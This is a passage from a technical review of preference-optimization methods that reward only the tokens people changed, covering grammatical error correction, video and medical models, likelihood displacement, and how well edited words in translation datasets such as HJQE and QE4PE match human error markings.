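In their pairs, the better response is a person's correction of a learner's sentence. The worse response is the model's own attempt at correcting it, chosen from several as the one with the largest edit distance from the human version. ERRANT then finds the spans where the two differ. For LLaMA2, the first token of each span gets a weight of 8, the other tokens in the span get 4, and all remaining tokens get 1. The weighted log-probabilities are summed without a normaliser, so the terms for a shared opening still cancel when the two scores are subtracted. The loss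 also includes a margin that the gap between the scores should exceed.

The first token gets extra weight because a model can often complete the rest of an edit once that token is right. Liang and colleagues corrected the first token of each span in wrong attempts, then let the model regenerate what followed. This gave scores 5.2 and 6.7 points higher on two datasets than replacing those tokens alone.

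The scores are $F_{0.5}$, which weights precision more heavily than recall. Precision is the share of the model's edits that match a human reference, and recall is the share of the reference edits that the model makes. Each cell below gives the score on CoNLL-14 and then on BEA-19, two standard tests of English.

| Training | LLaMA2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 67.64 / 72.26 | 68.86 / 73.37 |
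| Ordinary DPO | 67.44 / 72.55 | 69.26 / 73.53 |
| DPO with a margin | 67.90 / 73.05 | 69.36 / 74.01 |
| Margin and one weight for all changed tokens | 68.39 / 74.40 | 69.70 / 75.41 |
| Full method | 68.95 / 74.75 | 70.26 / 75.91 |

Adding the weights to DPO with a margin raised scores by 0.9 to 1.9 points with both models and on both tests. Adding them to three other preference losses raised scores by 0.8 to 2.2 points. These results support weighting changed tokens much more consistently than RLHF-V's ablation does.

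Without a normaliser, weights of 4 and 8 also make training stronger overall. When most of the gap comes from changed tokens, multiplying their log-ratios has much the same effect as raising $\beta$. The ablation sets every weight to 1, which removes both the emphasis on changed tokens and the extra strength. Setting every weight to 4 would have been a useful further test, because it removes only the emphasis.

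Most of the improvement comes from precision. On BEA-19, the full method reduced LLaMA2's unnecessary corrections from 1,450 with ordinary DPO to 1,111, while missed errors rose slightly, from 1,899 to 1,945. The weighted loss trained the model to leave more text unchanged, which this task rewards.

The choice of the worse response affects the score far more than the weights do. When Liang and colleagues used the learner's uncorrected sentence as the worse response instead of the model's own attempt, the BEA-19 score fell from 74.75 to 37.67. Precision dropped from 77% to 34%, although recall rose from 66% to 70%. They suggest that the model had learned to correct sentences blindly. Every difference in these pairs is a necessary correction, so training on them doesn't discourage unnecessary changes, whereas the model's own attempts contain both missed errors and needless edits. The same problem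 could affect any model that learns to revise text from pairs of drafts and corrections.

### Rewarding only the changed words

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, remove the unchanged words from the comparison. Their method, RRPO, trains models to answer questions about videos. They hid parts of the video frames and shuffled the frames, which led the model to give wrong answers. A language model then matched each wrong detail with the right one from a reference answer. For long answers, it also rewrote the reference to include the wrong details, so that the two texts had the same structure.

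With $C_w$ and $C_l$ for the changed tokens of the better and the worse answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in C_w} d_t-\beta\sum_{t\in C_l} d_t\Big)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{w,<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{w,<t})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next token have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when they are identical. The paper's printed formula gives this term the opposite sign, which would reward drift, so the version here follows the paper's description.

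The first part of the loss depends only on the key details, and Sarkar and Etemad worry that a model could satisfy it by naming the right objects in short or incoherent answers. To discourage this, the KL term ties the policy to the reference model at every position of the better answer, including the unchanged ones.

They also argue that RRPO is more stable because its gradient is smaller. Their proof gives an upper bound on each gradient, proportional to the number of tokens in the comparison. For the stroke pair, that would be 29 tokens for DPO and 15 for RRPO, but the ten tokens of the shared opening cancel in DPO, which leaves 19. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller gradient. The measured drift is better evidence. The KL divergence from the starting model was about 1 after RRPO and 20 after DPO.

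The ablation separates the two parts of the loss and measures the average percentage-point gain of LongVU, a 7-billion-parameter model, on four video tests.

| Training | Average gain |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.7 |
| Dense DPO | 0.9 |
| Changed words only, without KL | 0.6 |
| Whole answers, with KL | 1.7 |
| Changed words only, with KL (RRPO) | 2.5 |

Rewarding only the changed words is no better than DPO unless the KL term is present, in which case it adds 0.8 points. Most of that gain comes from one test of how well models follow the order of events, where the score rose from 54.3% to 56.5%. The localised reward added nothing on the two general tests of video understanding.

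*Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to medicine, building each preference pair from the model's own answer to a question about a scan or its report on an X-ray. If the answer contains a clinical error, a language model replaces only the wrong statement, such as "left" where the finding is on the right. If the answer is correct, the language model introduces a plausible error. Either way, both versions keep the model's own style and differ only in clinical content.

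The method, FIRE-MPO, rewards only these spans and measures KL in both directions. RRPO's direction penalises the policy for giving low probability to words that are likely under the reference model, and the other direction penalises it for giving high probability to words that are unlikely under the reference model. A smaller part of the loss lowers the probability of the correct answer when the area of the scan that supports it is obscured.

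The average score of HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, rose from 61.2 to 64.5 with DPO, 68.2 with RRPO and 69.7 with FIRE-MPO. Without any KL term, the average was 61.5, and the score for X-ray reports fell from the untrained model's 71.6 to 58.4. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues conclude that such a sparse reward is usable only with a regulariser.

That conclusion may be too general. The scores without KL are identical to those reported for Mask-DPO, an earlier method that also localises the reward, so the comparison may involve more than the KL term. The collapse also seems to depend on the model, because with another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, Mask-DPO scored 66.1 without a KL term, compared with 65.3 for RRPO.

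Another experiment varied the pairs and the loss separately on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images. DPO scored 62.0% with pairs in the style of short reference answers and 64.3% with minimally edited pairs. FIRE-MPO's loss scored 63.8% and 68.1% with the same pairs. The localised loss helped more when the changed words were the clinically important ones. This fits the idea behind edit-derived rewards, but the loss also includes the KL terms and the obscured scans, which may explain some of the gain.

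Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also examined which words received the reward. They scored the same correct X-ray reports with three models, trained with FIRE-MPO, DPO, and a method that weights whole pairs by clinical importance. The FIRE-MPO model gave medical words the highest log-ratio of the three in 59% of reports, compared with 14% for the DPO model. Some difference was expected because FIRE-MPO's loss puts the reward on those words.

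Labels for localised training can also come from sources other than edits. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records which of 160 kinds of object are present in each of 5,000 images. During reinforcement learning, a program splits each new description into short segments and checks the objects in each one against this record. All tokens in a segment share one reward. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the untrained model scored 76.5 on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage. GRPO, using the same record, lowered the score to 69.9 because the model avoided errors by mentioning fewer objects. Segment-level rewards raised it to 82.8. This effect is much larger than those in the edit-based ablations, but the reward also penalises segments that mention no objects, which directly discourages saying less.

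### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses' scores widens, even if both responses become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the better response's probability during training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which can be worse than both responses in the pair.

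Nearly identical pairs can cause this through the unchanged words after an edit. Suppose an edit corrects 2012 to 2015, and the model gives the next word, "and", a probability of 0.8 after 2012 and 0.9 after 2015. DPO pushes the logit of "and" down with a strength of 0.2 in the original and up with a strength of 0.1 in the correction. If the network hardly distinguishes the two contexts, the logit falls in both, so "and" becomes less likely even after the right year, although it is part of the better response. Giving changed tokens more weight makes this effect relatively smaller, and RRPO avoids it by leaving unchanged tokens out of its comparison.

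But displacement can happen even when the two answers share no words. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

In their explanation, a model chooses its next token by computing a vector from the context and comparing it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the difference between the stored vectors for "No" and "Never". Both words express negation, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of that shared meaning. The remainder can point towards unrelated words, or even towards "Yes". The vectors for two years are presumably also similar, so a correction from 2012 to 2015 could have the same problem however the loss weights it.

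An earlier account by Pal and colleagues (2024) had linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues tested this on two public preference datasets. They sorted the pairs by edit distance, trained on groups of 512, and found that edit distance didn't predict which groups would show displacement. Their own measure ranked the groups correctly. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's context vectors over the better and the worse response, the measure is

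$$\text{CHES}=h_w\cdot h_l-\lVert h_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. When two texts are nearly identical, $h_l$ is close to $h_w$ and the score is close to zero, the highest possible value for vectors of equal magnitude. Corrections that change only a few tokens may therefore be prone to displacement. The public datasets contain few pairs as similar as an original and its minimal edit, because they consist mainly of separately generated responses.

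This can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the rate instead. Adding a term for imitating the better response also prevented the drop, but raised the rate less.

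Several preference losses include a term of this kind to keep the better response likely. Pal and colleagues designed one of them, DPO-Positive, for this problem. RRPO's KL term serves a similar purpose by keeping the policy close to the reference model on the better response.

In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model on machine translations and their human post-edits. Fine-tuning on the post-edits alone also made the uncorrected translations more likely. Training with a preference loss alone made both versions less likely in English–German, with a larger drop for the uncorrected translations.

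The best results came from fine-tuning first and then using a preference loss. For English–German, the share of test pairs in which the model gave the post-edit the higher probability rose from 58% to 62% with fine-tuning, 68% with the preference loss and 70% with both in sequence. Fine-tuning was necessary for English–Russian because the starting model often translated the instruction instead of the text, and the preference loss alone left its quality score at 72.9 out of 100. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 93.6, and fine-tuning followed by a loss that combines imitation and preference raised it to 94.8.

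Their preference loss, IPO, aims for a fixed gap, which is 5 for every pair with their settings, instead of widening the gap without limit. Berger and colleagues note that when two texts share a long opening, the remaining tokens must produce the whole gap. If only the year differs and later words contribute nothing, the model must make 2015 about 150 times more likely relative to 2012 than before. In a pair with 50 differing tokens, each needs to contribute an average of only 0.1. A fixed target therefore requires the largest change per token in the smallest corrections.

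### One edit per pair

CH-Wang and colleagues tested how much correction a preference pair should contain. Their annotators marked disliked spans in responses written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same model then revised each response one disliked span at a time. This produced 277 chains of revisions, with 1,303 steps in total. Each step gives a pair of responses that differ in one revised passage. The losses did not weight tokens, so any localisation came from the pairs.

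Four people made 263 comparisons of the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts. GPT-4 judged responses to 138 prompts. The results are Elo scores, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training | Pairs | Elo, people | Elo, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on the final rewrites | none | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choice between two responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
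| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single steps, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All single steps | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

CH-Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the gap between each model and the best one. By human judgement, training on all single steps was significantly better than no training, fine-tuning alone, and training on choices between two responses, though the last difference was barely significant, with an interval from 4 to 247 points. The differences from the other three models were not significant. By GPT-4's judgement, training on all single steps was also significantly better than training on pairs with only the first edit.

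The experiment therefore supports training on revisions, but gives no clear evidence for isolating one edit per pair. With equal numbers of pairs, single steps scored 8 points higher than full rewrites when people judged and 15 points lower when GPT-4 judged. The advantage over ordinary choices may also not come only from the data, because the models trained on revisions were first fine-tuned on the final rewrites and used a different preference loss.

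First edits and sampled single steps each provide 277 pairs that isolate one edit, but people rated the models trained on them 95 points apart. The sampled steps may be more varied because they come from anywhere in the response, while the first edit is always the earliest. Another possible reason is that DPO and similar losses cancel the shared text before an edit but not the unchanged text after it, so an early edit leaves much more unchanged text in the loss than a late one.

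CH-Wang and colleagues report that ordinary DPO sometimes degenerated catastrophically on the single-step pairs. They tried four losses, including DPO-Positive, on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. APO-down, which belongs to a family of losses designed for very similar responses, did best on every kind of revision pair. Ordinary DPO did best only on pairs of independent responses.

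## Do changed words match the words people mark as wrong?

The methods described so far use changed words to locate errors in the original. Checking whether this works requires people to mark wrong words without correcting them. Comparing their marks with the edits gives edit precision, which tests premise 1 (what was changed was wrong), and edit recall, which tests premise 2 (what was wrong was changed). The most useful data come from machine translation, where people both correct output and mark errors in it.

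### Marking and correcting the same talks

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people correct and mark errors in German machine translations of English TED talks. The participants were native German speakers with advanced English, and eight of them studied translation or interpreting. The researchers split each talk into three parts. Participants corrected the translations in one part, marked errors in another, and chose between the two for each sentence in the third. Each person handled about 100 sentences per mode. They marked errors by highlighting the incorrect words, and made corrections by deleting, inserting or replacing words. They were not told to keep their corrections small.

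Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors. Correctors also changed more than twice as many words as markers marked. Correctors left only 3 of 1,035 sentences unchanged (0.29%), while markers found nothing to mark in 273 of 1,042 (26.2%).

Edit precision would be below one half if the markers found every error and the two sets of sentences were equally bad, but neither assumption is safe. The two modes covered different parts of the talks, although an automatic check found no drastic difference in quality. Everyone corrected first, so they may have been tired or used to the model's German when they started marking. The model was also weak by current standards, so nearly every sentence may have needed some repair. The rates alone don't show whether the correctors changed too much or the markers marked too little.

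### Over-editing and surviving mistakes

In one example, the model translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". "Dicker" is the wrong word for a dense forest, and replacing it with "dichter" would have fixed the sentence. The corrector instead wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", which also replaces "war" with a longer phrase that means much the same thing. That phrase requires "einen" instead of "ein". A diff therefore marks three of the five original words as changed, although only "dicker" was wrong.

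Kreutzer and colleagues found what they call over-editing, in which people edited translations that were already accurate and fluent. The researchers chose their examples from corrections that differed from an independent reference translation, so the examples don't show how common over-editing is.

Some errors survived correction, which Kreutzer and colleagues call the "telephone game" effect. It affects mistranslations that read well, especially when the sentence has more obvious problems elsewhere. In one example, a speaker mentioned a program called "cadnano" and the model wrote "Caboano". The correction kept the invented name, so SALT would reinforce it.

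Another speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the ocean as it is now. In the model's German translation, "today" instead describes when the speaker is looking. The corrector replaced "heute" (today) with "täglich" (daily), which keeps the misreading. Edit recall would still count "heute" as a caught error, as it did when an editor changed a false "half" to "halves".

### Agreement on how much to change

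The participants seemed to agree with each other more when correcting sentences than when marking the words that were wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.542 for correcting and 0.201 for marking. When people worked on the same sentences again, their agreement with their own earlier work was 0.820 for correcting and 0.522 for marking.

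These figures measure agreement on how much of a sentence people marked or changed, not on which words, because Kreutzer and colleagues first reduced each annotation to the share of words marked or changed. Two correctors who rewrite opposite halves of a sentence would therefore count as agreeing perfectly. The low figures for marking show that markers differ in how much they find wrong, and that one person's strictness varies from one attempt to the next. A mismatch between edits and markings can therefore also come from inconsistent marking.

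### Training on human and random markings

Kreutzer and colleagues then fine-tuned the translation model on each kind of feedback. For corrections, they used ordinary imitation. For markings, they trained on the model's own translation $\hat y$, maximising

$$\sum_{t}\delta_t\log p(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

with $\delta_t=0.5$ for accepted words and $-0.5$ for marked ones. This is the same idea as FIGA's and SALT's penalties, except that a person chose the words directly.

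The table compares the results on other parts of the talks. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with a reference translation, so higher is better. For TER, lower is better.

| Training | BLEU | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| Markings, marked words ignored | 24.4 | 57.5 | 44.0 |
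| Markings, marked words penalised | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, from corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One score per sentence, from markings | 24.5 | 57.6 | 43.8 |

The model trained on markings scored as well on BLEU and TER as the model trained on corrections. Making all the markings took about as much work as making a fifth of the corrections. Three bilingual raters judged 64% of the translations from the model trained on markings to be at least as good as the original model's, compared with 65.2% for the model trained on corrections.

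Human markings beat random ones significantly, by 0.5 BLEU, but this doesn't isolate the effect of location because the number of marks also differed. The random control marked each word with a probability of one half, while the human markers must have marked fewer than half of the words, since correctors changed more than twice as many words as they marked. If the control used the same weights of 0.5 and −0.5, its average weight was zero, while human marking gave a positive average and mostly reinforced the model's own translations. Moving each sentence's human marks to random words would have been a better test, because it keeps the number of marks the same.

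The random control shows that human marks contain some useful information, either about where the errors are or about how bad each sentence is. But some of the gain needs no human judgement, since even random marks improved TER and METEOR significantly. The model may have benefited from further training on the language of the talks.

The sentence-level scores separate location from amount more cleanly because they give every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that a person marked or changed. With markings, this lowered the results by 0.1 BLEU and 0.4 METEOR, so the location of the marks added very little. With corrections, no measure got worse, although this version was apparently trained on the model's own translations, without the corrected words. As printed, the formula sets the weight to the share of marked or corrected words, which would reward the worst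 sentences most, so the intended weight is presumably the share of words that people accepted.

These results count against premise 4, that placing reward on the changed words trains better than scoring the whole response. But the test used only about 1,000 training sentences, and the total gain was only 0.7 BLEU. Kreutzer and colleagues also suspect that comparing translations with references hides differences, because over-editing leads the model to learn good wording that differs from the reference.

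### Two sets of labels for the same translations

A stricter comparison needs markings and corrections of the same sentences. *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) makes this possible with HJQE, a dataset that adds error markings to MLQE-PE. The OK and BAD tags in MLQE-PE come from post-edits. For HJQE, translation graduates marked errors in the English–German and English–Chinese translations without seeing those post-edits. Two people marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, the sentence went to two others until a pair agreed.

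| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the training set | 112,342 | 120,015 |
| Words the editors changed | 31,621 (28.1%) | 65,204 (54.3%) |
| Words the markers found wrong | 10,804 (9.6%) | 19,952 (16.6%) |
| Highest possible edit precision | 34% | 31% |

Yang and colleagues give only these totals, not the number of words with both labels, so the last row assumes that the editors changed every marked word. If they missed some, edit precision is even lower. The totals aren't enough to calculate edit recall.

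The totals also limit the Matthews correlation between the two sets of labels to at most 0.52 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, even with perfect edit recall. By comparison, Kanojia and colleagues' two sets of tags from the same post-edits agreed at 0.963.

The mismatch also shows up in whole sentences. Of the 1,000 sentences in the German validation set, 468 have no marked error, but only 78 have no changed word. So at least 390 sentences, or 42% of those with changed words, have no marked error. In the Chinese set, 499 sentences have no marked error and 5 have no changed word, so the share is at least 50%.

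Part of this gap follows from the instructions. Markers were instructed to mark words that distorted the meaning or broke the grammar, and to ignore synonyms and punctuation. Counting poor synonyms as errors would raise the edit precision. The repeated rounds of marking may also have favoured short lists of errors, since two people can agree most easily that nothing is wrong. But a strict definition suits premise 1, because the premise is most doubtful for edits like "halves stroke risk", which change the wording but not the meaning.

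One of the two main reasons Yang and colleagues give for the mismatch is that editors replace words with synonyms and reorder phrases. In one Chinese example, the editor moved "I am very happy" from the beginning of the sentence to the end and changed "asked" to "invited". The tags mark all these words BAD, but the human markers accepted them.

The other reason is that people and diffs divide errors differently. For example, a man "impaled on hooks" in the source is bumped on the hook in the Chinese translation. People marked the whole clause, but the diff tagged only scattered parts of it because some of its words also occur in the correction. The scattered tags may be more useful for training here, because "bumped" is the word that needs replacing and penalising the whole clause would also discourage the harmless words around it. Low edit recall against such markings therefore doesn't always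 mean that the editor missed something.

*Rethink about the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, compares the lengths of the runs of consecutive words marked by people and by the diff. People marked fewer runs than the diff at every length, so the extra words in the diff aren't just isolated articles or commas.

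### Predicting edits and predicting errors

Because a reward model trained on edits has to generalise from them, it might in principle average out the unnecessary ones. In an experiment that bears on this, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on each set of labels for the 7,000 Chinese training sentences, then tested each version against both sets. The table shows the Matthews correlation between predictions and labels.

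| Trained on | Tested on edit tags | Tested on error markings |
|---|---|---|
| Edit tags | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Error markings | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The model trained on people's edits was only half as good at finding errors as the one trained on words people had marked as wrong. Different thresholds may explain some of the loss, because a model trained to tag half of all words will tag too many. Still, learning from thousands of edited sentences doesn't remove the mismatch between changed words and marked words. A discriminator like *TLCR*'s would likewise learn an editor's consistent habits.

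Yang and colleagues also tried to clean the labels automatically. They treated ordinary human translations as corrections of machine output and derived tags from the differences. For each BAD phrase, a program substituted the corresponding phrase from the human translation and measured the change in a language model's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If the perplexity hardly changed, the program relabelled the phrase OK. Pretraining on the raw tags before fine-tuning on human markings lowered the Matthews correlation by 0.015 for German and raised it by 0.005 for Chinese. Pretraining on tags from the better of two cleaning methods raised it by 0.014 and 0.028, respectively.

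Such a filter could remove some unnecessary edits before they become rewards, but it measures predictability instead of truth. Replacing 2012 with 2015 in the stroke sentence would barely change the perplexity, so the filter would probably remove the BAD tag from the one factual error. It also leaves "asked" tagged BAD in Yang and colleagues' own example, although the markers found the word acceptable.

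### Grave errors and small edits

Edits also give little indication of how serious an error is. In MLQE-PE, raters scored each translation from 0 to 100, and other people corrected it without seeing the scores. In one example from Fomicheva and colleagues, a man "enjoys rubbing the rusted bars" of his cage, but the Chinese translation has him rubbing the rusted pub. Raters gave it 33, which means major mistakes under their guidelines, but its HTER was only 0.33, or about one edit for every three words.

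The editor also replaced one verb for rubbing with another. A diff gives both replacements the same label, so a method with one fixed penalty for changed words would penalize the harmless verb as much as "pub".

The translation mentioned earlier with an HTER of 1.00 and a score of 73 is an example of the opposite. Its source describes two fighters who battle to a standstill and leave each other comatose. The Chinese translation is rather literal, and the editor rewrote it to read better. Nearly every word would count as a mistake in training, although the meaning was right.

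Across whole datasets, the correlation between HTER and the raters' scores ranges from −0.76 for Romanian–English to −0.14 for English–Japanese. A perfect match would be −1. English–Chinese, where editors changed more than half of the words in the training set, is near the weak end at −0.21. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how serious the errors are in some language pairs. The edits may still have been necessary, since one serious mistake should lower a rater's score more than several small ones.

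Kanojia and colleagues looked for such conflicts in their collection of translations to and from South Asian languages. Their test set has 1,149 sentences that scored low for their language pair but needed unusually little editing, and 123 that scored well but had many BAD tags. The first group could contain errors that the editors missed. In English–Tamil, editors left 94% of the sentences in this group unchanged.

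But for English–Tamil, "low" scores go up to about 82 out of 100, and Kanojia and colleagues chose the test set to contain many difficult cases. These sentences are better evidence of two people disagreeing about the same text than of editors overlooking many serious errors.

Their collection also suggests that instructions can limit over-editing. The editors of the English–Malayalam translations had to make the smallest change that conveyed the meaning of the source, and they left 44% of the translations untouched. Kreutzer and colleagues used different talks and a different translation model, so instructions don't fully explain why only 0.29% were left untouched in their study. Even so, people can correct a text without changing every sentence.

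### Precision and recall in newer data

The dataset from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) has nearly everything needed to measure directly how often changed words match marked errors. Professional translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. For 148 passages in each language, a second group of translators marked the errors in the machine translation and in all of its corrected versions. *QE4PE* uses these markings to compare the number and kinds of errors before and after editing, and finds that editing generally improved quality. It doesn't report how many of the changed words the second group had marked as errors.

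Kanojia and colleagues also include error markings for some Hindi translations, but the error positions are complete for only 709 of the 2,327 passages that also have quality scores. They don't compare the markings with post-edits either.

An error-detection model can serve as a rough substitute for the missing markings. XCOMET learned to flag errors from human annotations, and Sarti and colleagues tested how well its flags predict edits. For a fair test, they used the edits of translators who had seen no flags. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, report similar figures for corrections of encyclopedia text. Treating the flags as the errors turns their results into estimates of edit precision and edit recall:

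| Translations | Edit precision | Edit recall |
|---|---|---|
| English–Italian, encyclopedia text | 26–32% | 51–60% |
| English–Italian, medicine and social media | 35% | 14% |
| English–Dutch, medicine and social media | 24% | 28% |

The ranges in the first row come from two sizes of XCOMET. The other rows count characters instead of words, which lowers edit recall. If an editor changes only the ending of a flagged word, the remaining letters count as errors left unchanged. In addition, the Italian translators in the second row edited only 5% of all characters.

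Edit precision is close to the upper limits of 31% and 34% from HJQE, but this agreement is weak support because XCOMET misses errors, and edit precision would rise if it flagged more of them. Its flags coincide with edits more often than chance. For the medical and social media texts, randomly placed flags would give an edit precision of 18–19% and an edit recall of 6% for Italian and 16% for Dutch. Edits are therefore informative about errors, but many of them change words that an error detector doesn't flag.

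Sarti and colleagues also compare a dataset in which annotators marked about 5% of words as errors with two others in which editors changed 17% and 34% of words. This matches the general pattern, but the datasets also used different texts and translation models. The marked translations came from a newer and probably better model, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between marking and editing.

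### Errors that markings miss

Some of the changed words that count against edit precision may be real errors that the markers overlooked. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed existing error annotations of translations. The annotations followed MQM, a standard scheme in which raters mark each error and give its type and severity. Raters made the fewest changes to their own earlier annotations and more to other people's. A main benefit of the second pass was that raters found errors missed the first time.

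Missed errors probably don't explain the whole gap. For edit precision to reach even 50% in HJQE's German data, about 15,800 changed words would have to be wrong. The markers found 10,804 wrong words, so they would have to have missed about a third of the real errors, and the editors would have to have changed all of the real errors. For Chinese, the markers would have to have missed almost two fifths. A single tired annotator could miss that many, but it is less likely when two people had to agree on each sentence.

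Markings also miss some errors even on a second pass, because a person who can only highlight existing words can't mark a missing one. In one talk, the model left "ordinarily" out of its German translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", so there was no German word to mark. When Kreutzer and colleagues' participants could choose between correcting and marking, many corrected sentences that needed insertions or reordering and marked those that had only wrong words. They also asked for a way to mark missing words and wrong word order.

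HJQE has the same weakness. In its German training set, the markers tagged only 640 gaps between words as missing something, while the tags from post-edits included 5,483. Yang and colleagues explain that markers tend to treat an omission and a nearby error as one problem and mark only the words that are there. For this reason, the researchers left gaps out of their tests of the marked data.

Omissions explain little of why editors changed three times as many words as markers marked, because inserting a missing word changes none of the original words. They matter more when a diff pairs the inserted words with leftover words, as it did with "in adults under 65". Word order can explain more of the surplus, because a diff often counts a moved word as changed even when the move was necessary, and markers have no obvious word to mark when the order is wrong.

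Markers and correctors can also miss the same errors when they lack context, and then edits and markings can match perfectly and both be wrong. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants didn't know who was speaking, so they couldn't tell that "I am a nomadic artist" needed the feminine "Künstlerin" in German. HJQE's markers likewise saw sentences without the surrounding text.

Planting errors avoids these problems, because the researchers know where the errors are. Sarti and colleagues added 13 critical errors to the translations before the professionals corrected them. For one, they removed the negation from "No significant differences were found", and for another they replaced an enzyme's name with a different one. The altered translations still sounded natural. Translators who saw highlights on suspicious words corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those who saw none, so professionals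 working without help left some critical errors in the text. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

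## How far edit locations depend on the editor

If only about a third of the words editors change match errors that other people mark, the rest must have other causes. An editor can change a word because it has a defect that most readers would fix, because of a stable personal habit, or by chance, in which case the same editor might have left it alone on another day.

### Defects, habits and chance

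Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two responses into preferred behaviour, superficial bias and random variation in wording, which correspond to these three sources. They argue that the random variation only slows learning, but a model that learns the bias can earn reward by exploiting it.

The same reasoning applies to edits. Score a phrase +1 when an editor adds it and −1 when an editor removes it. For edit $i$ by editor $j$, the score is roughly

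$$s_{ij} = d + h_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $d$ is the part all editors share, $h_j$ is the editor's habit and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is chance, which averages zero. Over $n$ edits by one editor, the chance part of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 edits instead of 100 it is ten times smaller, but $h_j$ is as large as before. Adding more editors shrinks the habits too, but only where they differ. If all the editors follow the same style guide, its rules become part of $d$ and look just like defects.

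### Two editors and the passive voice

Suppose Anna and Ben edit drafts about the stroke drug, and the prompt gives 2015 as the year of approval. Both change 2012 to 2015 wherever it appears. Anna also turns every passive sentence ("the drug was approved") into an active one ("regulators approved the drug"), while Ben does the reverse. Each gets 100 drafts, half of them passive and half active.

In *TLCR*, a token's reward is the share of its appearances in which the editor added it, minus the share in which the editor removed it. Here, each phrase counts as one token. Anna removes the passive phrase all 50 times it appears, so its reward is −1. The active phrase appears 150 times. She adds it 50 times, and it appears twice for each of the 50 drafts where she keeps it, once in the original and once in the correction. Its reward is 50/150, or 0.33.

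| Training data | Passive | Active | Wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's edits | −1 | +0.33 | −1 |
| Ben's edits | +0.33 | −1 | −1 |
| Equal numbers from both | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Three quarters from Anna | −0.33 | +0.20 | −1 |

A reward model trained on Anna's edits penalises a harmless passive as heavily as a wrong year, and training it on more of her edits won't change that. Anna's and Ben's habits cancel only if they edit equal amounts of the same kind of text. If she edits medical notes and he edits contracts, the reward model can learn her habit for medical notes and his for contracts.

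### The same texts, edited by different translators

*QE4PE*, a translation study by Sarti and colleagues, measured how much editors differ. It involved 42 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. In the main task, 12 translators per language corrected the same 325 passages. One group saw plain machine translations. The other three groups also saw suspicious words highlighted, based respectively on XCOMET, the translation model's own uncertainty, and the edits of three earlier translators. Each group had one fast, one average and one slow translator per language, judged by a warm-up task.

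Individual differences are clearest in the group without highlights. Each row below is one person, and the figures are the share of characters they changed.

| Translator | Medical abstracts | Social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, fast | 1% | 7% |
| Italian, average | 5% | 14% |
| Italian, slow | 2% | 5% |
| Dutch, fast | 2% | 7% |
| Dutch, average | 19% | 32% |
| Dutch, slow | 10% | 18% |

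Sarti and colleagues found that one Dutch translator changed nearly ten times as much of the medical text as another. They also found that whether a passage stayed unedited depended significantly on the editor, and they call this choice highly subjective.

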